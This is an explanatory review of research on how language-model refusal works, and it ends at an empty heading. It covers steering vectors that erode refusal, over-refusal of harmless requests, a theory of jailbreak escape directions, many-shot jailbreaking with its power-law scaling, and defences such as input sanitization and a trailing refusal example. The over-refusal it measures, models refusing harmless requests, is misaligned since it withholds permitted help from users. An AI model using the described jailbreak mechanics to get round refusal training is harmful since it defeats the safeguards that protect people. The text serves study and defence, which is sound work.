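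The distance to the edge of such a region also depends on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations towards concepts such as gender and wealth until the output changed by a set amount. Pushes towards one concept changed the output sooner than pushes towards a mixture of two. The effect was modest. For gender and wealth, their fitted curve implies that a push towards an even mixture had to go about 6% further than if only the size of the push mattered. Neither study tested refusal, but if refusal works similarly, no single distance can describe how far a request lies from the boundary.

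### Steering for harmless purposes

Developers sometimes steer models for ordinary reasons, such as reducing unnecessary refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested one vector meant to make models more compliant and another meant to make them reply in JSON, a structured data format. They built both from harmless instructions, and both worked as intended. In Gemma 7B, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised valid JSON replies from 69% to 81%.

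Xiong and colleagues used t-SNE to plot Llama 3 8B's activations at a late layer in two dimensions, and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful prompts to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. They interpret this as a shrinking safety margin.

Behaviour also changed, but not by matching amounts. The measure of behaviour was how often each model refused harmful requests from another test set, SorryBench, with no jailbreak.

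| Model | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 53% | 70% |

In Llama 3, the JSON vector lowered refusals by only 2 percentage points, although more than half of the plotted prompts had crossed the line. The classifier that counted these refusals probably missed many of them. The same model refused 86% of the time without steering and 30% with the compliance vector, according to a second judge. This 56-point drop is close to the 60.8% in the plot, but harmful answers on HarmBench rose by less, from 2% to 38.5%.

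The percentages in the plot are hard to interpret because a steering vector has no fixed direction on a t-SNE plot, so the α(w·v) calculation does not apply there. The researchers also call the line only illustrative. A better test would be to check whether the prompts that crossed the line were the ones the model then answered.

The compliance vector unsurprisingly weakened refusal, since it is the reverse of a direction that separates refusing replies from compliant ones. The JSON vector is more informative because it was built only to control formatting, yet it raised the share of harmful answers on HarmBench from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B. This is possibly because a reply in JSON cannot open with an apology, which would fit the finding that both vectors changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the reply.

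The loss of safety was also partly avoidable. In this test, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 4% of HarmBench requests without steering and 36% with the pure compliance vector. When the researchers instead built the vector from compliant replies to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones, the rate was 5%.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested something close to the α(w·v) prediction. They steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, and compared each vector's effect with its cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Under one simple jailbreak, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Vectors that opposed the refusal direction generally led to more harmful answers. Refusals of harmless requests also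 rose with a vector aligned with the refusal direction and fell with one opposed to it.

If the refusal direction were the w in the calculation, removing a vector's overlap with it should have eliminated the vector's effect on safety, but the effect shrank by only 11% to 25% on average. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also act on other directions involved in refusal, or that later layers restore the removed overlap.

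In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) instead searched for the part of each vector whose removal best restored refusal while preserving the intended effect. They measured the share of harmful requests that models answered, averaged across several attacks.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed from the vector | Learned direction removed from the vector |
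|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The two Qwen models were safer with steering than without it because the search rewarded any extra refusal, as long as it did not disturb harmless replies too much. The usual refusal direction is evidently good for predicting which vectors weaken safety, but a margin calculated from it alone could be badly wrong.

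### Harmless requests near the boundary

Some harmless requests also seem to lie near the boundary. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses principal component analysis to plot last-layer activations for harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and a third group of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The third group often lies between the other two. One prompt in it asked for a humorous picture of a politician that respected the politician's rights, and Llama 2 7B refused it as disrespectful.

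A prompt's position on the map was also somewhat related to whether models refused it. Many prompts in an existing over-refusal test set lay close to ordinary harmless prompts, and models rarely refused them. Pan and colleagues used position to choose prompts for a harder test in seven languages, assuming that a straight boundary was a good enough approximation.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports a greater overlap between malicious prompts and the harmless ones that models wrongly refuse. A probe trained on benign and malicious prompts classified these over-refused prompts much like malicious ones. The paper argues that training a model to refuse malicious prompts will therefore push it towards refusing the harmless ones. But a probe that reacts to alarming words would give the same result even if the model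 represented the two groups differently. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as questions about killing a computer process.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a drawback of widening the refusal region. Ideally, a model would refuse every request in a chosen harmful set and answer all others, but training can also make it refuse harmless requests on the same topic. Suppose harmful requests have a projection of 7, the boundary is at 4.5 and a borderline harmless request is at 4. Moving the boundary to 3.5 widens the harmful requests' margin from 2.5 to 3.5, but the model now refuses the borderline request. To avoid this, training would have to move harmful requests further from nearby harmless ones instead of just moving the boundary.

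Maskey and colleagues found that over-refusals are scattered by task, which complicates this picture. On a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means clean separation, different tasks scored 0.45, but refused and answered requests within a task scored only 0.17. With so little separation within tasks, moving a single boundary would be a poor way to fix over-refusal.

The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement, because a two-dimensional map mainly shows the largest differences among its prompts. Maskey and colleagues mixed several kinds of task, so their map mainly separated prompts by task. Pan and colleagues chose groups of prompts that differed mainly in how harmful they were or looked.

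### Directions that lead out of refusal

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a theoretical reason why safety training might always leave some way to bypass refusal. Ideally, refusal would depend only on the model's estimate of how harmful a request is. They define a refusal-escape direction as a small change to the input that shifts the model towards answering without changing that estimate.

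Suppose a model refuses when 3h + s exceeds 5, where h is the registered harm and s is something irrelevant, such as formality. A request with h = 2 and s = 1 has a total of 7, so the model refuses it. Lowering s to −2 brings the total to 4, and the model answers, although h is still 2. With a single harm direction, the escape direction is

R = g − u(u·g)

where g is the input change that moves the model towards answering fastest and u is the harm direction, with length one. Here g = (−3, −1) and u = (1, 0), so R = (0, −1), which lowers s and leaves h alone.

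The theory assumes that, for very small changes near a harmful request, only certain directions affect the registered harm. It treats the input as continuous, although users can only choose whole tokens. It also assumes that the relevant functions are analytic. This is a strong form of smoothness in which a function's values in one small patch determine its values across the whole connected region. For example, two polynomials that agree everywhere between 0 and 0.1 agree everywhere.

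Chen and colleagues trace an escape direction back through the network and split it exactly into contributions from different operations. Some of these contributions vanish only if the attention and feedforward parts behave in one particular way near harmful requests. One such contribution comes from any mismatch at the end of the network between registered harm and the refusal signal. The same parts must also produce good answers to harmless requests. If these two requirements correspond to different analytic functions, no setting of the network can satisfy both exactly, because parts that match one function near harmful requests must match it everywhere in the region.

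The trade-off that the theory derives between safety and usefulness is conditional. The researchers did not prove that the two functions differ in every real model, and they acknowledge that a practical defence may not need to eliminate escape directions completely. The difference between exact and approximate matters a lot here, because no polynomial can equal 0 throughout one interval and 1 throughout another, but one can come as close as desired to doing both. The theorem also does not involve distances, so a request could have an escape direction and still have a very wide margin.

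Their experiments covered five models and five kinds of jailbreak, with 100 pairs of refused requests and successful jailbreaks for each combination. To calculate escape directions, they first needed a harm direction, and they used the direction to which the model's refusal was most sensitive at the original request. The escape direction is therefore zero at that point by definition. Adding blank tokens produced a nonzero escape direction, but the harm direction did not cover the new positions, so any sensitivity at those positions counted as escape.

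Along a gradual path from each request to its jailbreak, escape directions also accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering. This result too follows from the definition when a jailbreak only adds tokens and leaves the original request intact.

Many paths produced a harmful answer within their first 5%, but this may not mean the margin is narrow. These networks rescale activations before each attention and feedforward layer, so a token added at 5% of its normal strength may act much like one at full strength. The experiments illustrate the theory but do not test its general claim. The researchers propose several tests, including comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones and checking whether suppressing escape directions makes jailbreaks less successful.

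### Why clear separation does not mean a wide margin

Harmful and harmless prompts can look far apart on a plot even if a tiny change would end refusal. Suppose the two groups are 5 units apart on a two-dimensional plot, but refusal also requires a third quantity to stay above 0.9, and that quantity is 1 for every harmful request. Principal component analysis would leave it out of the plot because it varies so little, yet lowering it by 0.1 would end refusal. High classifier accuracy doesn't show that the groups are far apart either, because a classifier can reach 100% however small the gap between them is.

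Maps can still help identify which requests a model is likely to refuse wrongly, or which steering vectors deserve a safety test. Measuring how far a request lies from the boundary, like telling a switch from a graded direction, requires pushing activations by increasing amounts on one request at a time. The pushes also have to cover many directions, including those in which real prompts, such as long ones filled with examples of compliance, move activations.

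## Prompts filled with many examples of compliance

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next English word without being told to. Attention carries information from the examples to the token the model is processing, and the network's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt.

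Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in a likely way, which can work against refusal. After a long transcript in which an assistant has answered every harmful request, another answer is a likely continuation, though safety training makes it less likely. Prompting a model with such a transcript is called many-shot jailbreaking, and each example in it is a shot. Researchers can add shots a few at a time while keeping the final request the same, which helps them tell whether refusal is a switch or a graded quantity.

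### Harmful answers and the number of shots

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all of which are now old. Their prompts contained from 1 to 256 examples of compliance, or "shots". The longest prompts had only recently become possible, because the amount of text that models could take in at once had grown during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

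All five models answered yes-or-no personality questions as a malevolent character by the time the prompt contained around 128 examples. The team tested harmful requests on Claude 2.0 and counted harmful replies with a classifier that was about 98% accurate on hand-labelled examples.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
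| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Almost nothing happens up to 8 shots, and then the rates climb. This looks like a threshold, but counts can hide gradual change, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6, so lower values mean that the harmful reply is more likely. On average, the values followed a power law:

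negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. K is the floor the curve approaches as n grows, C sets how far above K the curve starts, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0.

| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

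Each fourfold increase in shots halves the negative log-likelihood of the harmful reply, including the first increase, when the model would still almost never give that reply. A smooth law can therefore explain why the count of harmful replies stays flat at first and climbs later. This fits a graded quantity much better than a switch that does nothing until it flips, although the published curves are averages, which can hide abrupt flips in individual requests.

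The measure also mixes compliance with wording. The probability of a particular reply is the chance that the model complies at all, multiplied by the chance that it then uses exactly those words. If the chance of complying rose from 0.01% to nearly 100%, the negative log-likelihood would fall by only about 9. The values for full replies to harmful requests were in the hundreds, so the curves may largely reflect the model learning the style of the examples. The yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because the reply is one word, and their results also followed the power law. But they test whether a model takes on a character, which is not quite the same as whether it refuses a request.

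Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when they tested the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions about logic, trivia and common sense. They suggest that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to prevent without damaging a useful ability. Similar curves are only modest evidence for a shared mechanism, since different processes can produce power laws. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they learned faster from both harmless and harmful examples.

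### Intercept and exponent

When K is zero, plotting the power law with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line. The intercept is the line's height at the start, which C determines, and the exponent is its steepness. A defence can raise the line or flatten it, and these have very different consequences. The number of shots needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to some value t is

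n = (C/t)^(1/α)

The table applies this to the example above, with t set to 1.

| Change to the model | C | α | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Higher intercept | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Smaller exponent | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |
| Exponent of zero | 8 | 0 | No number is enough |

Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and the slope through supervised training and reinforcement learning. Training mainly raised the intercept. It made harmful replies less likely when the prompt contained few shots, but each further increase in shots still helped the attack about as much as before. A model that accepts only short prompts might be safe in practice, because the required number of shots might not fit.

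They then trained models specifically to give harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful shots, and tested them with up to 30. With either kind of training, the intercept rose again, while the exponent and K hardly changed. After enough supervised training, harmful examples still had their effect, but examples of good behaviour no longer made good behaviour more likely, presumably because the model already behaved that way without them.

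Adding written warnings before and after the user's text worked better. At 205 shots, the warnings reduced harmful replies from 61% to 2%, while putting 20 examples of refusals before the harmful examples reduced them only to 54%. Anil and colleagues had not yet tested how much the warnings would interfere with ordinary use.

### Examples as evidence

One explanation for the difference between intercept and exponent is that the model treats each example as evidence about what kind of text it is reading. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) developed a law based on Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief. It starts with a prior, the probability of each kind of behaviour before any examples, and every example then shifts the balance. In a simplified form with two kinds of behaviour,

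log-odds after n shots = log-odds before any shots + n × (evidence per shot)

Suppose the odds that the assistant is one that complies start at 1 to 10,000, and each example in the prompt doubles them. The chance is about 9% after 10 examples and 93% after 17. The log-odds rise by the same amount with every example, but the share of compliant answers stays near zero at first and then rises quickly. If safety training makes the starting odds 16 times worse, the same rise happens four examples later.

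Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its chat training. The training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still raised that probability close to 1. They conclude that the training did not make the behaviour harder to learn from examples, which matches the unchanged exponents in the earlier study.

The Bayesian law's fit is weak evidence that models reason this way, because three alternatives, including the power law, fit about as well. Across seven chat models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the alternatives. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models are Bayesian learners. Bigelow and colleagues also treat examples as accumulating evidence, and their model, which covers steering too, reproduced the many-shot curves.

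Experiments on small networks suggest that training can change more than the prior. Arora and colleagues trained these networks from scratch on artificial data, then trained them further to favour one of five patterns. A small amount of supervised training mainly changed the prior. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed how the networks modelled the individual patterns. Larger networks needed more training to stop examples in the prompt from bringing back an unwanted pattern.

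### A defence that changes the exponent

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported that training can flatten the slope after all. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite reply. They combined this with input sanitization, which strips the markers that would let text in a user's message pass for earlier assistant turns.

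The table gives the slope of the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood as the number of examples increases. A negative slope means that more examples make the bad reply more likely.

| Test set | Sanitization only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
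| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Training removed the downward slope in three of the four sets and halved it in the other. The second and third sets came from sources that the training had not used, so the model had learned more than how to handle particular questions. Training also changed the model's behaviour. At 48 shots without sanitization, two judge models rated 3% to 4% of the original model's replies in the insult test as appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% after training. On the first set of harmful requests, the share rated appropriate rose from about 55% to 98%.

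After training, the model did just as well as before on a harmless task that it could only learn from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. This suggests that a defence need not damage in-context learning in general. The trained model did somewhat worse in long ordinary conversations, where the judges more often preferred the original model's replies.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from the earlier one because their training included sanitized prompts. The length of the training prompts may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts at least as long as those they tested. A slope that is flat within the range of training might become steep again beyond it. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test this because they kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens. For the first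 set of harmful requests, they estimate that bad replies would return at around 256 shots, which would take about four times as many tokens.

Other developers have also tried training against these prompts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that Meta reported such an improvement for Llama 3.1, which Ackerman and Panickssery still found vulnerable before their own training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in other material are meant to redirect the model. Even a very low jailbreak success rate at one prompt length can't show whether a defence changed the exponent, which requires measurements at several lengths.

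### How activations drift

The power law describes the model's output. To study what happens inside the model, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request. They recorded the activation at the final token in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and plotted it on a two-dimensional map, which they had built with principal component analysis from a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts without examples.

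With one example of compliance in the prompt, the activations were mostly among those of the harmful prompts. With 16, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side, and the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 examples lay between these two in order, although the request was the same each time. A graded quantity would produce these intermediate clusters, but a switch with two fixed internal states would not.

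This two-dimensional map is linear, so unlike t-SNE, it cannot show an ordering that is absent from the activations. However, a long prompt may move the activations much further in directions that the map leaves out. Chen and colleagues describe the drift as nearly linear, but the number of shots doubled at each step, so equal steps on the map would mean that each additional shot had less effect than the one before.

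Crossing to the harmless side also did not determine whether the models gave harmful answers. In tests with 32 shots, Llama gave harmful answers to 63.5% of requests from HarmBench and Qwen to 39.5%. Chen and colleagues elsewhere give the same two figures for 64 and 256 shots, so the exact number of shots is uncertain. Either way, many requests did not get a harmful answer, even with more examples than it had taken to move the cluster across. The middle of the map is evidently not where the models stop refusing, and boundaries drawn by probes have the same problem.

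### One safety example at the end

Chen and colleagues also tested a defence, SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example of a harmful question being refused after the user's request. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that received harmful answers when the prompt contained 32 shots.

| Model | No defence | With the safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
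| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

In the two smaller models and two others, the rates stayed about as low when the researchers increased the number of harmful examples to 256. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.6 percentage points across two test sets, and scores on ordinary tasks fell very little. The models evidently still answered the user's request most of the time, so the extra example probably didn't lower the rates just by distracting them.

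These results measure only replies, so they don't show that the example moves activations back towards the harmful side of the map or changes the exponent. A model could give very few harmful answers at 256 shots while the log-odds of a harmful answer were still rising, as they were at the start of the power-law example.

### Whether examples act like fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues based the defence on a theory that the examples act like fine-tuning, or further training, that lasts for only one prompt. In this theory, harmful examples push the network in the direction that training on them would, and the safety example pushes it in the opposite direction.

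Part of the argument uses algebra to describe the effect of the examples as a change to the model's weights. Suppose one weight in a feedforward part is 3 and its input is 2, so the output is 6. If the examples change the input to 3, the output rises to 9. A weight of 4.5 with the original input would also give 9, so the examples can be described as changing the weight. The same holds for whole matrices, provided the original input is not zero. But it also holds for any other text that changes the input, including a recipe or a page of nonsense, so it doesn't show that the change matches the one that training on the examples would make.

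The theory also has to explain why more examples have more effect. In ordinary fine-tuning, the contributions of the examples add up. The formula that Chen and colleagues give for the movement of an activation Z instead takes an average:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) × (sum over the N examples of the effect of each example's gradient on Z)

A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the training error fastest, and η is the step size. If each example alone would move the activation by 2 units, 16 examples together would also move it by 2 (32/16), because the formula averages their effects. The formula therefore doesn't explain by itself why the drift grows with the number of examples, N. Something else, such as η, would have to increase with N.

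One candidate is a toy model from the 2024 study by Anil and colleagues, in which an attention head averages over the examples but also gives some attention to the marker that opens the text. If that marker gets four times the weight of any single example, the examples together get n/(n + 4) of the attention. Their share is 20% with one example, 50% with four and 80% with 16. The average push from the examples stays the same, but their total effect grows and gradually levels off. Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models work this way, but the toy model shows that the effect can grow with the number of examples without anything like fine-tuning.

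The defence is also hard to explain with this theory. In Llama, harmful answers fell to 58.0% with the safety example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. The displacement formula does not predict this difference, because a sum or an average is the same in any order. Chen and colleagues also write the defence as a correction to the request's activation, but attention in these models carries information only forwards, so an example placed after the request cannot change the request's activations, only those of later tokens, including the reply. A simpler explanation is that models give extra weight to the most recent example, which is a refusal when the safety example comes last.

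Prompt length may matter separately from what the examples contain. Kim and colleagues found that context length mattered more than the number or content of the examples, which is hard to reconcile with the fine-tuning theory, in which the model trains on that content. In tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as prompts grew longer, and some models refused more. A better test of the fine-tuning theory would compare how the same activations change when the prompt contains harmful examples, when a copy of the model is trained on those examples, and when the prompt contains equally long harmless text. The theory predicts that the first two changes point in the same direction and that the third does not.

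## Gradual pressure and sudden changes in behaviour

Many of the experiments so far compared an unmodified model with the same model after a direction was fully added or removed. Researchers can test intermediate strengths by adding a refusal direction in increasing amounts and recording how often the model refuses at each one. The shape of this strength curve should help distinguish a switch from a graded quantity, but only to a limited extent.

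### How refusal rises with steering strength

Joad and colleagues measured strength curves in Gemma 2 9B for all 11 of their refusal directions, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table shows four of the curves. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, followed by the share of harmless requests refused.

| Direction taken from | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
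|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for professional advice | 94%, 29% | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Requests for help with crimes | 95%, 22% | 98%, 66% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 95%, 24% | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% | 100%, 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 94%, 20% | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% | 98%, 88% |

Gemma's refusal rate for harmful requests is already close to its maximum at the lowest strength, so the results differ mainly in how often it refuses harmless ones. That rate rises across the whole range of strengths, and the directions differ most in the middle. At strength 30, the seven directions related to safety or over-refusal made Gemma refuse 56% to 82% of harmless requests, while the other four made it refuse 38% to 40%. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrinks as strength increases. For the crime direction,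 it falls from 73 percentage points at strength 10 to zero at strength 60.

Much of the difference between directions may be one of scale. The direction for humanising requests at strength 60 gives almost the same pair of rates (100% and 66%) as the crime direction at strength 30 (98% and 66%). This fits a single control knob that some directions turn less than others at a given strength, though refusal rates this close to 100% would look alike in any case.

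The start of the curves is less clear. Joad and colleagues say that both rates begin at 50% without steering, because they chose the requests so that half of each group had been refused before. But over-refusal at strength 10 was only 20% to 29%, so adding a small amount of a refusal direction would have had to cut refusals by about half. More likely, Gemma no longer refused many of the same requests when the researchers ran them again. For Llama 3 8B, they report unsteered rates of 44% and 26% rather than 50%.

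Llama's over-refusal rose only from 26% to 31% as the strength of the crime direction went from 0 to 1, and it was 100% at a strength of 2.5. That could be a sharp threshold, but there are no measurements between 1 and 2.5. (The accuracy figures beside the low-strength rates also don't match them, so the rates need some caution.)

Steering Gemma with a few sparse-autoencoder features showed the curve for harmful requests more clearly. With the ten strongest features from one safety category, refusals rose from 66% at strength 10 to 89% at 30 and 100% at 60. With features from unsupported requests, refusals rose from 54% to 58% to 71% at the same strengths.

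*Genesis Steering* (2026) provides another over-refusal curve, for the open chat model Tülu 3 8B. On 100 safe prompts from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, the model refused 16% without steering, 50% at strength 2, 98% at strength 4 and 100% at strength 6. At strength 8 it still refused everything, but 28% of the replies had broken down.

Theory predicts roughly this shape. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the response to steering in a simplified model follows an S-curve, which the context shifts left or right. The curve is a hyperbolic tangent, a rescaled version of the logistic curve.

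*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that at very large strengths, at the top of the curve, the output stops depending on the prompt, because the network rescales activations before using them. In the earlier graph-paper example, refused prompts averaged (5, 5) and answered ones (2, 1). Steering by 100 along (0.6, 0.8) moves these averages to (65, 85) and (62, 81). After rescaling to length one, both are about (0.61, 0.79). Strong enough steering should therefore produce equal refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests whatever mechanism produces refusal, so the middle of the curve is the part worth studying.

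### One formula for steering and examples

Examples in the prompt also apply pressure gradually. Bigelow and colleagues proposed a formula that combines the two kinds of pressure for a model that either shows some trait, such as a persona, or doesn't. As in the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues, the log-odds of the trait equal its log-odds before the examples plus the evidence from the examples.

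If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of shots, N. But the many-shot power law suggests that later examples add less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore discount the evidence, in effect letting the nth example contribute an amount proportional to n^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1. Adding up these contributions gives approximately

1 + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α) ≈ N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

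so the total evidence is γN^(1−α), where γ absorbs the constants. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and doubling it takes four times as many examples.

For steering, they assume that the log-odds can be read off an activation with a straight-line rule, like the score of a probe with weights w. Adding m times a direction d therefore shifts the log-odds by m(w·d), the same amount for every prompt. Writing a for w·d, and b for the log-odds with no steering and no examples, the full formula is

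log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The probability of the trait is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which is 50% when the log-odds are zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the trait becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

To illustrate with invented values, let a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The log-odds are then m − 4 + 0.5√N.

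| Shots | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, one unit of steering | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −3 | 5% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | −1 | 27% |
| 36 | −1 | 27% | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 73% |
| 256 | 4 | 98% | 5 | 99% |

One unit of steering moves the crossover from 64 shots to 36. It always adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability by 3 percentage points with no examples, 23 points at 64 shots and 1 point at 256. Someone who watched only the replies as examples were added might conclude that the model was immune to steering, then suddenly vulnerable, then immune again, even though the formula has no sudden jump.

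How sudden the change looks also depends on the scale of the shot axis. Without steering, the probability climbs from 10% to 90% between about 13 and 154 shots. The rise looks steep on a logarithmic axis, with long flat stretches on either side, and gradual on a linear one.

Suppose training makes the trait less likely at the outset by doubling b to −8. The crossover rises to (8/0.5)² = 256 shots, four times as many as before, but a long enough prompt would still reach it. Halving γ instead has the same effect because, without steering, the crossover depends only on the ratio of b to γ. To remove the crossover completely, γ would have to be zero, meaning that the examples carry no evidence. Doubling b resembles the earlier finding by Anil and colleagues that training mainly raised the intercept and left further examples about as effective as before.

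### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of 1,000 questions on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism. Each question asked whether the model would make a given statement. "Yes" matched the trait for half of the statements, and "No" matched it for the rest. The prompts contained 0 to 128 examples of answers that matched the trait.

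For each model and trait separately, the researchers tested all 725 combinations of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, averaged the results over 100 randomly drawn sequences per combination, and fitted a, b, γ and α to the averages. To check the fit, they hid the results for a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted them from the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossovers.

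Results for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were similar, although the crossover correlation in Qwen was lower, at 0.91. The formula also fit Llama 3.1 70B (correlation 0.98), but this model took on the traits after only a few examples. The fit was weaker for traits the model already tended to show, with a correlation of 0.87.

The main limit of these experiments is that they test only yes-or-no questions about a persona, not refusals of harmful requests. A one-word answer has two outcomes, and the researchers can read the probability of each directly from the network, but a reply to a harmful request may refuse, hedge, help with part of the task or switch between refusing and helping halfway through. The formula might also apply to refusal, since prompts with many examples affect responses to both persona questions and harmful requests.

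High correlations are also easier to get here than they might seem, because many of the averages are close to 0% or 100%. A formula that puts the transition in about the right place will correlate well with them. Predicted crossovers that were all exactly twice the true values would still have a correlation of 1 with those values.

The straight-line assumption about steering held only over a limited range, from −3 to 3 for three of the traits and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two forms of nihilism. With stronger pushes, agreement with the trait went to 50% instead of 100%, even in prompts full of examples. Rescaling would explain this if a huge push makes the model give the same answer to every question, since that answer matches the trait half of the time. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect in some cases.

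Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as changing the model's prior and examples as supplying evidence. The fit is stronger support for the claim that the two effects add than for this interpretation. In the worked example, 36 shots with one unit of steering give the same probability as 64 shots without steering, so it is impossible to tell from the reply alone which mixture of prior and evidence produced it.

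### Where the formula departs from a power law

The formula borrows its discount from the many-shot power law but does not reproduce that law. The power law describes the negative log-likelihood, which under the log-odds formula is

negative log-likelihood = ln(1 + e^(−log-odds))

When the log-odds are strongly positive, this is almost exactly e^(−log-odds), which falls towards zero faster than any power of N. The table compares the unsteered example above with a power law (with a floor of zero) that agrees with it at 16 and 64 shots.

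| Shots | Log-odds formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 0.018 | 0.23 |
| 1,024 | 0.000006 | 0.07 |

At 256 shots, the log-odds formula gives a probability of 98% and the power law gives 80%. They also differ at zero shots, where the power law has no value and the log-odds formula starts from b. Between 16 and 64 shots the two are indistinguishable, and real data with some noise and a modest range might not separate them either.

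The Bayesian law that Arora and colleagues fitted is a third possibility. It multiplies the number of examples by a constant efficiency coefficient, so the hundredth example adds as much evidence as the first. It fitted about as well as the power law.

### What averages hide

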